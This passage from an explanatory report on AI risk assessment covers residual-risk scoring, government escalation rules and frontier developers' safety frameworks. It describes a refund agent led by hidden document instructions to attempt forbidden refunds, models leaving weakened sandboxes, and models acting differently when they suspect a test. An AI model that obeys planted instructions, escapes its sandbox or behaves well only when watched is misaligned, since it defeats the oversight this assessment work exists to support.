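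It is doubtful that the safeguards justify that reduction. The mitigation questions cover matters such as audit trails, an appeals process, and whether the department has completed a privacy assessment. These are worth having, but a department can have all of them without knowing how many wrong decisions they prevent. It only has to be ready to supply documents on request. On Srivastava's ladder of assurance, most of these answers would show that a control is "present", and some that it is "designed", but none would require the measured results needed for "observed".

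The deduction also applies to the whole score, regardless of which risks the safeguards address. For example, good privacy measures can lower a score that is high because the decisions are hard to reverse. Consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 points, so a department could consult nobody and still reach 62.

The rule for unknown answers can also lower the score, because departments that don't know an answer must choose the lowest-scoring option. This is cautious for safeguards, since the department gets no credit for them, but it means an unknown risk is scored as if it were low. Under the ACT Government's *ACT AI Assurance Framework*, used in Canberra, agencies instead treat unanswered questions as medium risk and start with a pilot.

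The Canadian design has several strengths. The deduction can lower a system by at most one level, and a system with a raw score of 89% or more stays at Level IV whatever its department reports. Departments complete the assessment at the start of design and again before launch, when they must check that the answers match the system they built. They must also publish the final results, so outsiders can challenge them. Many questions are factual, so a reviewer can check the answers more easily than a guess at likelihood. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* quotes one from an early version of the assessment: "Who collected the data for training your system?"

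In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system used in processing claims, for example, the raw score was 30 and the mitigation score was 29. The mitigation score was too low for a deduction, so the current score was also 30, at Level I. At that level the directive required no peer review and no notice to the people affected. A deduction would not have changed the level, since Level I is the lowest.

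Research on a related question supports the tool's wide scope. In *Are We Regulating the Right Digital Systems?*, Bello y Villarino, Weatherall and colleagues (2025) analysed 163 automated decision systems used or planned by New South Wales agencies. Three-fifths of those they judged high-risk under the state's framework did not meet the EU's definition of AI, though this share is approximate because they had only brief descriptions of the systems. Canada's directive covers automated decisions of every kind, so it would not exclude a harmful system just because it runs on simple rules.

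That study does not test whether the 15% deduction is the right size. An audit could test this by comparing the rates of overturned decisions before and after the safeguards came in, for systems that got the deduction.

The team responsible for the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* calls it a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024). An earlier version had 51 risk questions worth 126 points and 34 mitigation questions worth 46. A risk score of 40 was 32% of the maximum in that version, which made it Level II, but it is 24% of the current maximum, which makes it Level I. Anyone comparing two published scores should first check that they come from the same version.

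### The refund agent after controls

The assessor can now fill in what remains on each of the agent's harm pathways:

| Pathway | Before controls | After controls |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payment | €80,000 a year | At most €800 a year, or €160 if the controls fail independently |
| Wrongful refusal | 500 customers a year | 500 customers a year |
| Fraud | No estimate | No yearly estimate; €1 million in a stress case |
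| Hardship | No estimate | No estimate |

The number of wrongful refusals stays at 500 because the order-record check and the reviewer look only at payments the agent is about to make, and a refused customer gets no payment.

An overall figure would hide this. A manager who hears that controls have cut losses by 99% will probably conclude that the agent is safe, although the harm that led to its high inherent rating is as large as before. The Australian tool allows the same mistake. The Digital Transformation Agency requires the overall inherent rating to equal the highest single rating, but doesn't repeat that rule for the residual rating. An assessor should apply it there too.

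The entry for hardship is "no estimate" because the retailer has no data on how many customers miss the return deadline through illness. That lack of data is a finding, and a blank cell could be mistaken for zero. Srivastava's invented refund agent has a similar entry for harm from the refund policy itself.

Insurance doesn't belong in the last column either. If the retailer insures itself against fraud, someone else pays for the loss but the fraud still happens, so Srivastava records insurance as a transfer of risk, not a reduction in harm.

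### The loss in a bad year

An expected loss is an average, so it can be small even when a disaster is possible. For this reason, Srivastava also requires a stress case for any system with authority to act at scale. The assessor describes a severe but plausible event, lists the assumptions and works out the loss. The assessor does not need to estimate the event's probability, because the purpose is to find out whether the organisation could withstand it.

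Suppose criminals get into the retailer's returns log and add false records. They submit 5,000 claims of €200 each. The order-record check fails because it finds a matching return for every claim. The reviewer sees the same records and approves the payments, so the retailer loses €1 million.

That is 1,250 times the €800 bound, which covers only ordinary errors. If the retailer put the chance of such an attack at 1% a year, it would add €10,000 to the expected yearly loss, far more than all the ordinary wrong payments together. But nobody has the data to say whether the chance is 1% or 0.01%. Financial firms sometimes calculate the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases, but Srivastava accepts such figures only when they rest on a defensible distribution of losses. The retailer has no such distribution, so it should report the €1 million on its own.

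The stress case also changes which controls look worthwhile. The reviewer reduces the expected loss in an ordinary year by at most €640, from €800 to €160, but prevents none of the loss in the stress case if they rely on the returns log.

A daily limit on total payments would do much more. The agent handles about 137 requests a day, so even if it paid €200 on every one, the total would be about €27,000. A limit of €30,000 would cap the loss from an attack over a two-day weekend at €60,000. The limit would have to be higher in busy periods, such as the weeks after Christmas. The limit would hardly affect the expected loss from ordinary errors, so an assessor who looked only at averages would see no reason to add it.

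The people and reports meant to stop an attack can also fail. If the daily report of unusual payments lists 5,000 items, staff may not review them all in time. Srivastava's stress cases for high-consequence harms therefore include a failure of the monitoring.

### What makes a residual risk acceptable

Article 9(5) of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to judge the residual risk acceptable both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. A provider therefore can't excuse one serious hazard because the others are small, or accept twenty hazards one at a time without considering their combined effect. The refund agent is not high-risk under the Act, but the test suits it because the residual risk from wrong payments would be acceptable, while the risk from wrongful refusals might not be.

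The Act doesn't define "acceptable". Safety regulators have long used a test called ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable", which sorts risks into three bands. Some risks are intolerable whatever the benefit, and some are so small that they need no further action. A risk in between is tolerable only if the organisation has reduced it until any further measure would be grossly disproportionate to what it would achieve. A review team that costs €200,000 a year and saves €640 would clearly be disproportionate if it had no other benefit.

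In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann maps the Act onto these bands. Banned practices are intolerable, high-risk systems are in the middle, and most other AI is broadly acceptable. On this reading, a provider may stop reducing a high-risk system's risk when the next measure would be grossly disproportionate. If even state-of-the-art measures leave the risk unacceptable, the provider should not release the system.

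The Act's wording only partly supports this. Article 9 requires providers to remove or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible", and that phrase does not mention cost. But if cost never counted, a provider could never stop, because one more test or one more reviewer is nearly always feasible. The Article also refers to an "appropriate balance" in implementing the measures. Teichmann's reading is therefore plausible, although a provider that rejects a feasible safeguard because of its cost should expect to have to defend that decision.

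Cost is a more doubtful reason for accepting a risk when the harm is to someone's rights. The argument for allowing it is that every decision process makes some mistakes, including one run by people, so a rule that tolerated no unfair decisions would rule out the clerks as well as the agent. The argument against is that the organisation weighing the costs often isn't the one harmed. The retailer gains from wrongful refusals, so a purely financial comparison would favour doing nothing about them.

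Suppose a second review of every refusal cost €25,000 a year and prevented all 500 wrongful ones, which is €50 per wrongly refused customer. ALARP doesn't determine whether €50 is too much to spend to make sure someone gets a refund they are owed, because that depends on how much the person's claim matters compared with the retailer's costs.

Teichmann acknowledges that the Act has no numerical thresholds for bias or loss of privacy, and that setting them takes political and ethical judgment. Developers make some of these choices when they design a system, and regulators and standards bodies make others. Teichmann would also judge the remaining harm by legal standards, such as whether the remaining bias is unlawful. Srivastava goes further on prohibitions, holding that no business benefit can justify an organisation breaching them.

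These positions suggest that the assessor should first check whether the residual harm breaks a law or a firm prohibition, because cost is no defence if it does. Only then should the assessor compare the cost of further safeguards with the harm they would prevent. The legal check depends on who is harmed as well as how many. The 500 wrongful refusals are a service failure if they are spread evenly among customers, but if 400 of them fall on customers who write in imperfect English, the retailer may be discriminating unlawfully.

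### Who decides, and what they can decide

The assessor estimates the risk, but someone with authority over the system has to decide whether to accept it. In the Australian tool, that is the approving officer. Srivastava separates the roles more strictly for high-consequence uses, where the approver can be neither the system's evaluator nor the owner of the business that benefits from it.

The approver has more options than yes or no. Srivastava lists five, one of which he calls "remediate" and which means repair:

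| Decision | What it allows | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | Use within stated limits | The agent pays and refuses refunds by itself |
| Restrict | Use only under tighter conditions for a fixed period | The agent pays, but a clerk confirms every refusal |
| Repair | No wider use until someone fixes and retests the fault | Engineers change how the agent reads receipts and test it on past refusals |
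| Escalate | No wider use until a higher authority decides | The refund manager asks the board about a possible €1 million loss |
| Stop | No use | Clerks take over all requests |

Eight rules limit the choice between deploying and restricting. In simplified form:

1. The authorisation names the approver and has a date and an expiry date.
2. It lists the changes or events that would invalidate it and the monitoring that would reveal them.
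3. The approver can't deploy a system if tests have disproved an important claim about it, or if nobody has shown that it respects a firm prohibition. Testers must set their thresholds before the tests.
4. The approver can't deploy while a claim about a high-consequence harm remains unresolved.
5. A restriction has limits on scope, exposure, time and the people affected. If a claim about a high-consequence harm is disproved or unresolved, the restriction must also include a tested control that prevents that harm.
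6. Only controls with evidence of effectiveness count.
7. For high-consequence uses, some evidence must come from outside the team that built or runs the system, and the approver must be independent.
8. Residual risk is an upper bound or an explicit "no estimate", and any exception to the rules expires.

The fifth rule is easy to overlook. Organisations often respond to doubts about a system by releasing it to 5% of users first. This reduces the total harm, but not the risk to each person in that 5%.

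Srivastava uses an invented refund agent to show how the rules work together. In the first tests, hidden instructions in a document led the agent to attempt forbidden refunds in 3 of 20 cases, so the approver restricted it to a test environment. After the added server control passed its retest, the approver allowed a pilot on 5% of customer requests for 30 days. Full deployment remained blocked because there was no evidence from realistic use that the prohibition on unauthorised refunds was effective.

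The retailer would learn little about its own controls from a pilot of that size. Five per cent of its requests over 30 days is about 205. At a 2% error rate, the agent would try to make about four wrong payments, and stopping all four is weak evidence that a check works. A pilot with no unauthorised refunds also can't prove that one will never happen. The retailer would have to decide beforehand how much evidence is enough, or it could keep extending the pilot indefinitely.

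Srivastava acknowledges that an approver can follow all eight rules and still release a dangerous system if the tests were poor.

The figures for the invented retailer support restricting the agent. It can keep paying refunds with the order-record check and a daily payment limit in place, while clerks confirm its refusals. The retailer should measure how many wrongful refusals the clerks catch before it lowers its figure of 500. The board should decide whether to accept the stress case, because a refund manager shouldn't be able to accept a possible loss of €1 million on the company's behalf.

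### Escalating on inherent or residual risk

Organisations also need a rule for when a decision must go to someone outside the project. They can base it on the risk before controls or the risk after them, and New South Wales has tried both.

From March 2022, New South Wales agencies had to submit a project to the state's AI review committee if its risk was still mid-range or higher after mitigation, according to the NSW Department of Customer Service's *Answers to Questions on Notice* (2024). In 2024, the state narrowed the rule so that only systems with high residual risk needed outside review, InnovationAus reported. A system with mid-range residual risk had to go through a pilot first, as Bello y Villarino and colleagues describe.

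The current framework uses the risk rating agencies get before counting mitigations. Any system rated high or critical must go to the committee, according to Digital NSW's *AI Review Committee*. The Australian Government Architecture website still describes the earlier rule, so agencies should check the state's page.

Western Australia uses residual risk as its main test for escalating a project. Under the WA Government (2025) framework, a project goes to an advisory board if any risk is still medium or higher after controls. Some projects go to the board whatever their residual risk, including those in listed high-risk fields, those that cost more than $5 million and those that keep sensitive or personal data overseas.

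| Rule | What sends a system to outside review |
|---|---|
| New South Wales, 2022 | Mid-range or higher risk after mitigation |
| New South Wales, 2024 | High risk after mitigation |
| New South Wales, current | High or critical risk before mitigation |
| Western Australia, 2025 | Medium or higher risk after controls, or a fixed trigger such as cost |

Escalating systems based on their residual risk leaves the committee more time for those that remain dangerous. It also encourages good safeguards, since a team can avoid a review by making its system safer. If every high-risk use goes to the committee however well its controls work, members may end up approving familiar chatbots in batches. The public chatbot that the NSW Government uses as its example of a high-risk system would need committee review under that rule.

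Because the project team estimates the residual risk itself, a team that overrates its controls gets a low rating, so nobody outside the team examines them. In Western Australia, teams count planned controls when they assess risk, so the rating may depend on safeguards that don't exist yet. Teams also have an incentive to underrate the risk. Bello y Villarino and colleagues note that officials have reason not to classify a system as AI, because doing so brings extra work and possible outside scrutiny, and a team has the same reason to rate its residual risk as low.

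Escalating based on inherent risk removes that opportunity, because a team can't cancel the review by making claims about its controls. Apolitical, a network for public servants, makes a similar point about the New South Wales framework, which generates the required steps from an agency's answers so that the agency can't decide for itself that nothing more is needed. Teams can still slant their answers about the system, but an outsider can more easily check whether an agent makes payments than whether its fraud screen works.

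Suppose a government has 100 AI systems with high inherent risk, and the teams report that controls have reduced the risk of 80 of them to low. If one in ten of those reports is wrong, eight of the 80 are still dangerous. A rule based on residual risk sends the committee only the other 20 systems, so it misses those eight. A rule based on inherent risk sends all 100, which gives the committee five times as much work but also a chance to find the eight.

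Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often teams are wrong about their controls, which a government can find out by reviewing a random sample of the 80. Until then, inherent risk is the safer trigger. A reasonable compromise would be to let a system skip the review only if an independent party has verified the controls that lowered its rating. The Australian Government already uses inherent risk as the trigger within each agency, where a system with a high inherent rating goes to a governance body whatever its residual rating.

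In both states, outside review is weaker than escalation in Srivastava's sense. New South Wales agencies keep full authority over the decision after the committee advises them. In Western Australia, the board's advice is also non-binding, and a project can go ahead during the review, so the system may already be making decisions about people when the advice arrives.

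## Staged assessment of frontier AI models

An outside company supplies the refund agent's language model. If this is a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models available, its developer has probably assessed it for a few catastrophic risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The retailer still needs its own assessment, but the developer has to make the same kind of decision about residual risk, with far more at stake.

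### How the order matches the three stages

Developers usually begin by testing what a model can do with few or no safeguards. They then examine how people will use it and its tendencies, such as how often it ignores instructions. Next they assess the safeguards and finally judge the remaining risk.

Anthropic's product names make these steps easier to follow. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, so anyone can use it. Organisations have to apply for access to Mythos, which has looser ones. They are therefore two configured systems with the same capabilities and different residual risks. For the previous version, Anthropic tested Mythos when it wanted to measure the model's underlying abilities and Fable when it wanted to know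 what ordinary users would experience, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests.)

Frontier model assessment matches the three stages only loosely in several places. A developer can't assess a frontier model one use case at a time, because customers find thousands of uses for it. Instead, the developer picks a few severe threats and assesses the whole model against each.

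Developers also rarely rate inherent risk. Most use capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk without new safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve developers' policies by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists these thresholds first among the shared elements. A threshold mostly concerns how much harm the model could help to cause, and hardly considers how many people will try to cause it. A model either reaches the threshold or doesn't, so the result doesn't distinguish a model just below it from one far below it.

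The line between attributes and controls is also less clear. A model's tendencies are system attributes, but developers shape them through safety training, which is a safeguard. Srivastava would not count that training as a deployment control because it depends on the model's judgment, though developers do rely on the training, sometimes heavily.

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, was the closest match to staged risk assessment. OpenAI rated each risk before and after mitigation, and could release a model only if every rating after mitigation was "medium" or lower. It dropped these paired ratings in the 2025 version.

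### The three developers' frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has a "high" threshold for models that could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a "critical" threshold for models that could open up new routes. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

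If a model reaches the "high" threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before releasing it. If it reaches "critical", OpenAI also needs them during development. An internal advisory group reviews separate reports on the model's capabilities and the safeguards, then makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, praises it for connecting tests to safeguards more clearly. But it criticises OpenAI for not setting a level of assurance, so it is unclear how strong the evidence for a safeguard must be. In R-BED's terms, a safeguard might have to be "verified", or it might be enough for it to be "designed".

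This version is still in use. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach when publishing a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets legal requirements.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. A third threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research, and Anthropic assesses it by whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. The policy has no comparable capability threshold for misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic instead makes a written argument about that risk.

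Anthropic presents its evidence in periodic Risk Reports and updates them in the system card for each new model. In the first report, from February 2026, Anthropic assessed risk based on what it knew about both its systems' capabilities and its safeguards. Anthropic's framework is the only one of the three that regularly produces something like a residual risk rating, such as "low" or "very low".

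Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose severe risks without additional mitigations. This is close to the definition of inherent risk. In April 2026 the company added lower Tracked Capability Levels. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent summary, these trigger a proportionate assessment once a risk becomes significant but before it becomes critical. The lower levels partly solve the problem that a single threshold shows only whether a model is above or below it.

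| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 2, April 2025 | 3.4, July 2026 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Thresholds | High and critical, in three areas | CB-1, CB-2 and AI research; a written argument for misalignment | Tracked and critical levels |
| Evidence | Automated tests, expert testing, a report on safeguards | Risk Reports, updated in system cards | Early-warning tests and a wider assessment |
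| Who decides | Company leaders, advised by an internal group | Anthropic; a trust can request outside review | An internal governance body |
| Is residual risk stated? | Only whether safeguards are sufficient | Yes, in words | Only whether the risk is acceptable |

The entry on who decides at Google DeepMind relies on *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a company that tracks changes to such documents. According to the summary, the internal body must approve a documented safety case, a structured argument that the risk is low enough, before Google DeepMind can release a model widely. Google DeepMind (2025) says its assessments end with an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable.

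### The stages in the EU code of practice

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which they may choose whether to sign. Before releasing a model, a signatory works through three stages:

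1. **Identify the risks.** Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer also has to look for others and write scenarios showing how each harm could happen.
2. **Analyse them.** The developer collects general information about the risk, tests the model, models the routes to harm, and estimates likelihood and severity. It continues to gather evidence after release.
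3. **Decide whether they are acceptable.** The developer compares each risk with tiers it has defined in advance, adds a safety margin, and then judges the overall risk.

The second stage covers capabilities, tendencies and "affordances", which are the tools and access that a model has in use. Tendencies and affordances are similar to the system attributes in an ordinary assessment. The third stage takes safeguards into account, so it is a judgment of residual risk. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer has to reduce it, restrict the model or keep the model off the market.

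The safety margin is the most useful part of the code for a careful assessor. It has to cover uncertainty about the tests and about how well the safeguards work, much as the upper bound does for the refund agent. But the code doesn't specify how large the margin should be, and developers define the tiers themselves.

The list of compulsory risks limits that freedom. In 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking mass manipulation as a risk under its own framework and planned to handle it mainly through rules for users, according to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). A developer that follows the code must still assess manipulation.

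Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 show that it can be hard to tell whether a model has reached a tier. A version without safety training ran simulated influence campaigns and scored within the range for Anthropic's second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test had become too easy to measure further progress and the targets were simulated people. Both reasons are valid, but they don't reduce the model's ability to persuade. A safety margin would be a reason to treat the tier as reached until a better test showed otherwise.

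### Claude Mythos 5.2, from test results to a rating

Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, and the biological results illustrate how it applies a capability threshold. Participants with access to the model had 16 hours for a task involving either rare earths or viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the virus group and 14 of the 16 in the rare earths group thought they couldn't have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days. The equivalent estimate for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days.

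But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in the model's work. It concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary that quotes these results, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the conclusion but asks what higher score would have changed it. The criticism is fair because a developer needs to set its threshold before testing, just as the retailer had to set its 1% limit before testing the order-record check. Participants also reported problems with the software around the model, so a better setup might have produced higher scores.

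It was less clear whether the model had crossed the threshold for AI research. METR (2026) tested the model before release and found it substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. METR later did a separate assessment with much more inside information. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz objects to that decision.

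METR's figure may not measure quite the same thing as Anthropic's threshold, which concerns the overall pace of progress and not researchers' productivity. If they do measure the same thing, a best estimate of 1.9 with a range that extends to 3 can't rule out a doubling. Under the Australian Government's rule for uncertain ratings, an assessor would choose the higher rating.

The rating for misalignment has a longer argument behind it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out a chain of claims, and the system cards for later models update it. In simplified form, the main ones are:

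| Claim | Stage it resembles |
|---|---|
| Models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly | Capability |
| Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Tendencies |
| Unknown severe misalignment that affects all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely | Tendencies |
| Expected harm from unknown misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low | Tendencies |
| Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Controls |
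| Safeguards are only somewhat likely to prevent one from unknown misalignment of the pervasive kind | Controls |

The last row shows how much the rating depends on the model's tendencies. If a model were misaligned throughout and nobody knew, Anthropic would have only moderate confidence in its safeguards. The low rating for that case therefore depends mainly on evidence that such misalignment is very unlikely, much of which comes from tests of the model's behaviour.

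Mythos 5.2 did well in those tests. Anthropic put it in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running software, and measured how often it used files or login details from outside the sandbox. It did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes settings as low, and Mowshowitz tentatively agrees.

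### A model that suspects a test

Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic also had investigators look for this suspicion in the model's internal activity during an automated audit. A judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test appeared to have shaped one of the model's choices.

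cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts reached that score, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. The criticism in the title is that Anthropic published how often the model noticed but hardly anything about how its behaviour changed as a result. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), found an even higher figure with an early version of the model, which considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases.

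A worst-case calculation shows why the effect matters. Suppose a model always behaves perfectly when it suspects a test, so that all its bad behaviour comes from the remaining cases:

rate of bad behaviour without suspicion = observed rate ÷ (1 − share of cases with suspicion)

With an observed rate of 3.1% and suspicion in 43% of cases, the rate without suspicion would be 0.031 ÷ 0.57, or about 5.4%. With suspicion in 96% of cases, it would be 0.031 ÷ 0.04, or about 78%.

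These figures come from different tests, so they are not estimates for Mythos 5.2. A model may behave the same whether or not it considers that it might be in a test, but the assessor can't assume this without evidence. The difference between 5% and 78% is too large to cover with a general caveat. The most useful experiment would be to run the same scenarios with the model's suspicion raised and lowered and compare the results, as the retailer did with its order-record check on and off.

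In its August report, Anthropic listed this problem as a limitation, acknowledging that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. It also warned that models might have stronger covert abilities than it thinks, that their capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly as they grow, and that some context-dependent misalignment could be harder to find and more harmful than expected. All four are serious caveats about the evidence for "low", so they are reasons to doubt the rating itself.

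### No agreed meaning of "low"

Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk during 2026. In April, its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for an earlier model rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August the company raised the rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The rating stayed at "low" in September and November.

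Nobody outside the company can tell how large that change was. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of unknown pervasive misalignment is 2% and the safeguards would fail to prevent a catastrophe in 40% of such cases. The overall chance of catastrophe is then 0.8%, or 4% if the chance of misalignment is really 10%. The retailer could compare its €800 with its profits, but here one reader might call both chances "low" while another might find even 0.8% intolerable for a catastrophe.

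The rating can also stay the same when the evidence changes a lot. It was "low" when Mythos 5 was one of the main models assessed, and it stayed "low" for Mythos 5.2, although Mythos 5.2 left the sandbox less than a tenth as often.

Developers reply that the science doesn't yet support precise figures. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling out its threshold for AI research had become increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgment than it would like. That is a good reason not to invent a probability, but a developer could still define "low" by stating the range it has in mind and the evidence that would raise the rating to "medium". The EU code's requirement for measurable tiers is a step towards this, but each company still chooses its own tolerance for risks that would mostly fall on other people.

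### Developers judging themselves

The company that assesses a frontier model has usually spent a lot of money on it and wants to sell it. Outside testers can reduce this conflict of interest, but their role is often smaller than readers of a system card might think.

For Claude Opus 5.5, for example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) cites external testing that was consistent with its conclusion about AI research. METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks. It did not aim to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any of its thresholds, and it did not assess alignment. Anthropic could review and edit METR's published summary, though METR approved the final text. The same arrangement applied to Mythos 5.2. METR was unpaid in both cases, which removes one source of pressure, but it still depended on Anthropic for access.

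Self-assessment can also miss plain failures of a safeguard. Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap from May 2025 to April 2026, when the filters were not running on contractors' chats. Anthropic relied on the filters in its assessments during that time. On Srivastava's ladder, a control like this is "present" in general, but nobody had observed it working in that part of the system. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's reading of the document, Anthropic retroactively worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing the gap.

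Anthropic's defenders can point out that the public knows about the gap only because the company disclosed it. Outsiders can't do the whole assessment, since only the developer has the training records and internal logs. According to Anthropic, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body it set up to help choose its directors, has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report since April 2026 and must approve the reviewers. The EU code goes further by requiring independent outside evaluators for most new models with systemic risk, although developers can proceed without them if they have searched and found nobody suitable.

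These are improvements, but the developer still decides, so an outside reviewer who can only comment is in much the same position as the New South Wales committee.

### Tests that can't find a limit

To show that a model is below a threshold, a developer needs tests that the model fails. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, but could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities without more hard tasks. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it sometimes misread subtle instructions and made poor choices about what to measure.

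A test can also understate a capability when the testers don't elicit the model's best performance. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts and keeping the best. It considered the risk of a serious underestimate low.

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evaluation gap" in which results from tests before release don't reliably predict how a model will behave in real use. It adds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, and that there is still little evidence of how well most safeguards work in practice. On this account, the methods are useful for finding dangers but not mature enough to prove that none exist.

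Developers have responded by making harder tests and using other kinds of evidence. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's unreleased "Model 2" scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. A test with scores in that range can still measure improvement. Anthropic also considers its staff's experience and measures its own pace of research. This evidence is more realistic than a test but slower to collect, and some of it is available only after employees have begun to use the model.

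Google DeepMind's lower capability levels also help when testers can't tell exactly how capable a model is, because the developer can start adding safeguards well before the model reaches the threshold.

### Commitments that can change

Anthropic's policy has had nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed in the first version to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The February 2026 rewrite replaced that commitment with published safety goals and Risk Reports. Later versions also changed the thresholds. Anthropic revised the definition of CB-2 in May 2026, and the August report used an updated threshold for AI research.

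Critics think this makes the promises nearly worthless. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. A reader commenting on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees describing the old policy as an explicit commitment and inviting people to hold the company to it.

Under OpenAI's framework, the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports. OpenAI would first have to confirm that real-world risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

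The main reply is that a pause by one careful company may not reduce the overall risk if less careful rivals continue. Anthropic also argues that a policy for a fast-moving technology has to change as the company learns. When it announced the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. It clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate.

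Karnofsky, who helped develop the original idea with METR, defends the changes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One original aim was to create urgency, since a company that couldn't train its next model without certain safeguards would work hard to build them.

That aim is also the best argument against the rewrite. A threshold creates urgency only if the company expects to stop when the safeguards aren't ready. Freedom to pause doesn't create urgency, because Anthropic would have it without any policy. The argument about rivals may still be right, and a firm promise that makes the world more dangerous is not worth keeping. But that argument makes the release decision depend on what other companies do as well as on the model's own risk, so a release doesn't show that the developer found the risk acceptable in itself.

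California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish their frameworks and, within 30 days of any material change, to publish the new version with a justification. A developer can still loosen a threshold shortly before a model reaches it. Anyone comparing two ratings should therefore check which version of the framework applied to each and whether the threshold changed.

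## Making the assessment auditable and keeping it current

Anyone comparing two ratings needs to know which rules and evidence produced each of them. An assessment is auditable if someone who had no part in it can use the file to do four things:

- trace each rating to its evidence
- apply the same rules to that evidence and get the same rating
- see who made each decision, and when
- see what has changed since then

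### The records an auditor needs

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes a report card that gives the assessment date, the assessors, the system's name and version, the assessors' level of access, and their assumptions. A separate log records the completion date, every risk scenario the assessors worked through, and their reasons for each rating. The level of access is easy to leave out, but it matters because an assessor who could only chat with the refund agent has weaker evidence than one who could also read its payment logs.

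The retailer's file would need at least these records:

| What the auditor wants to do | Records |
|---|---|
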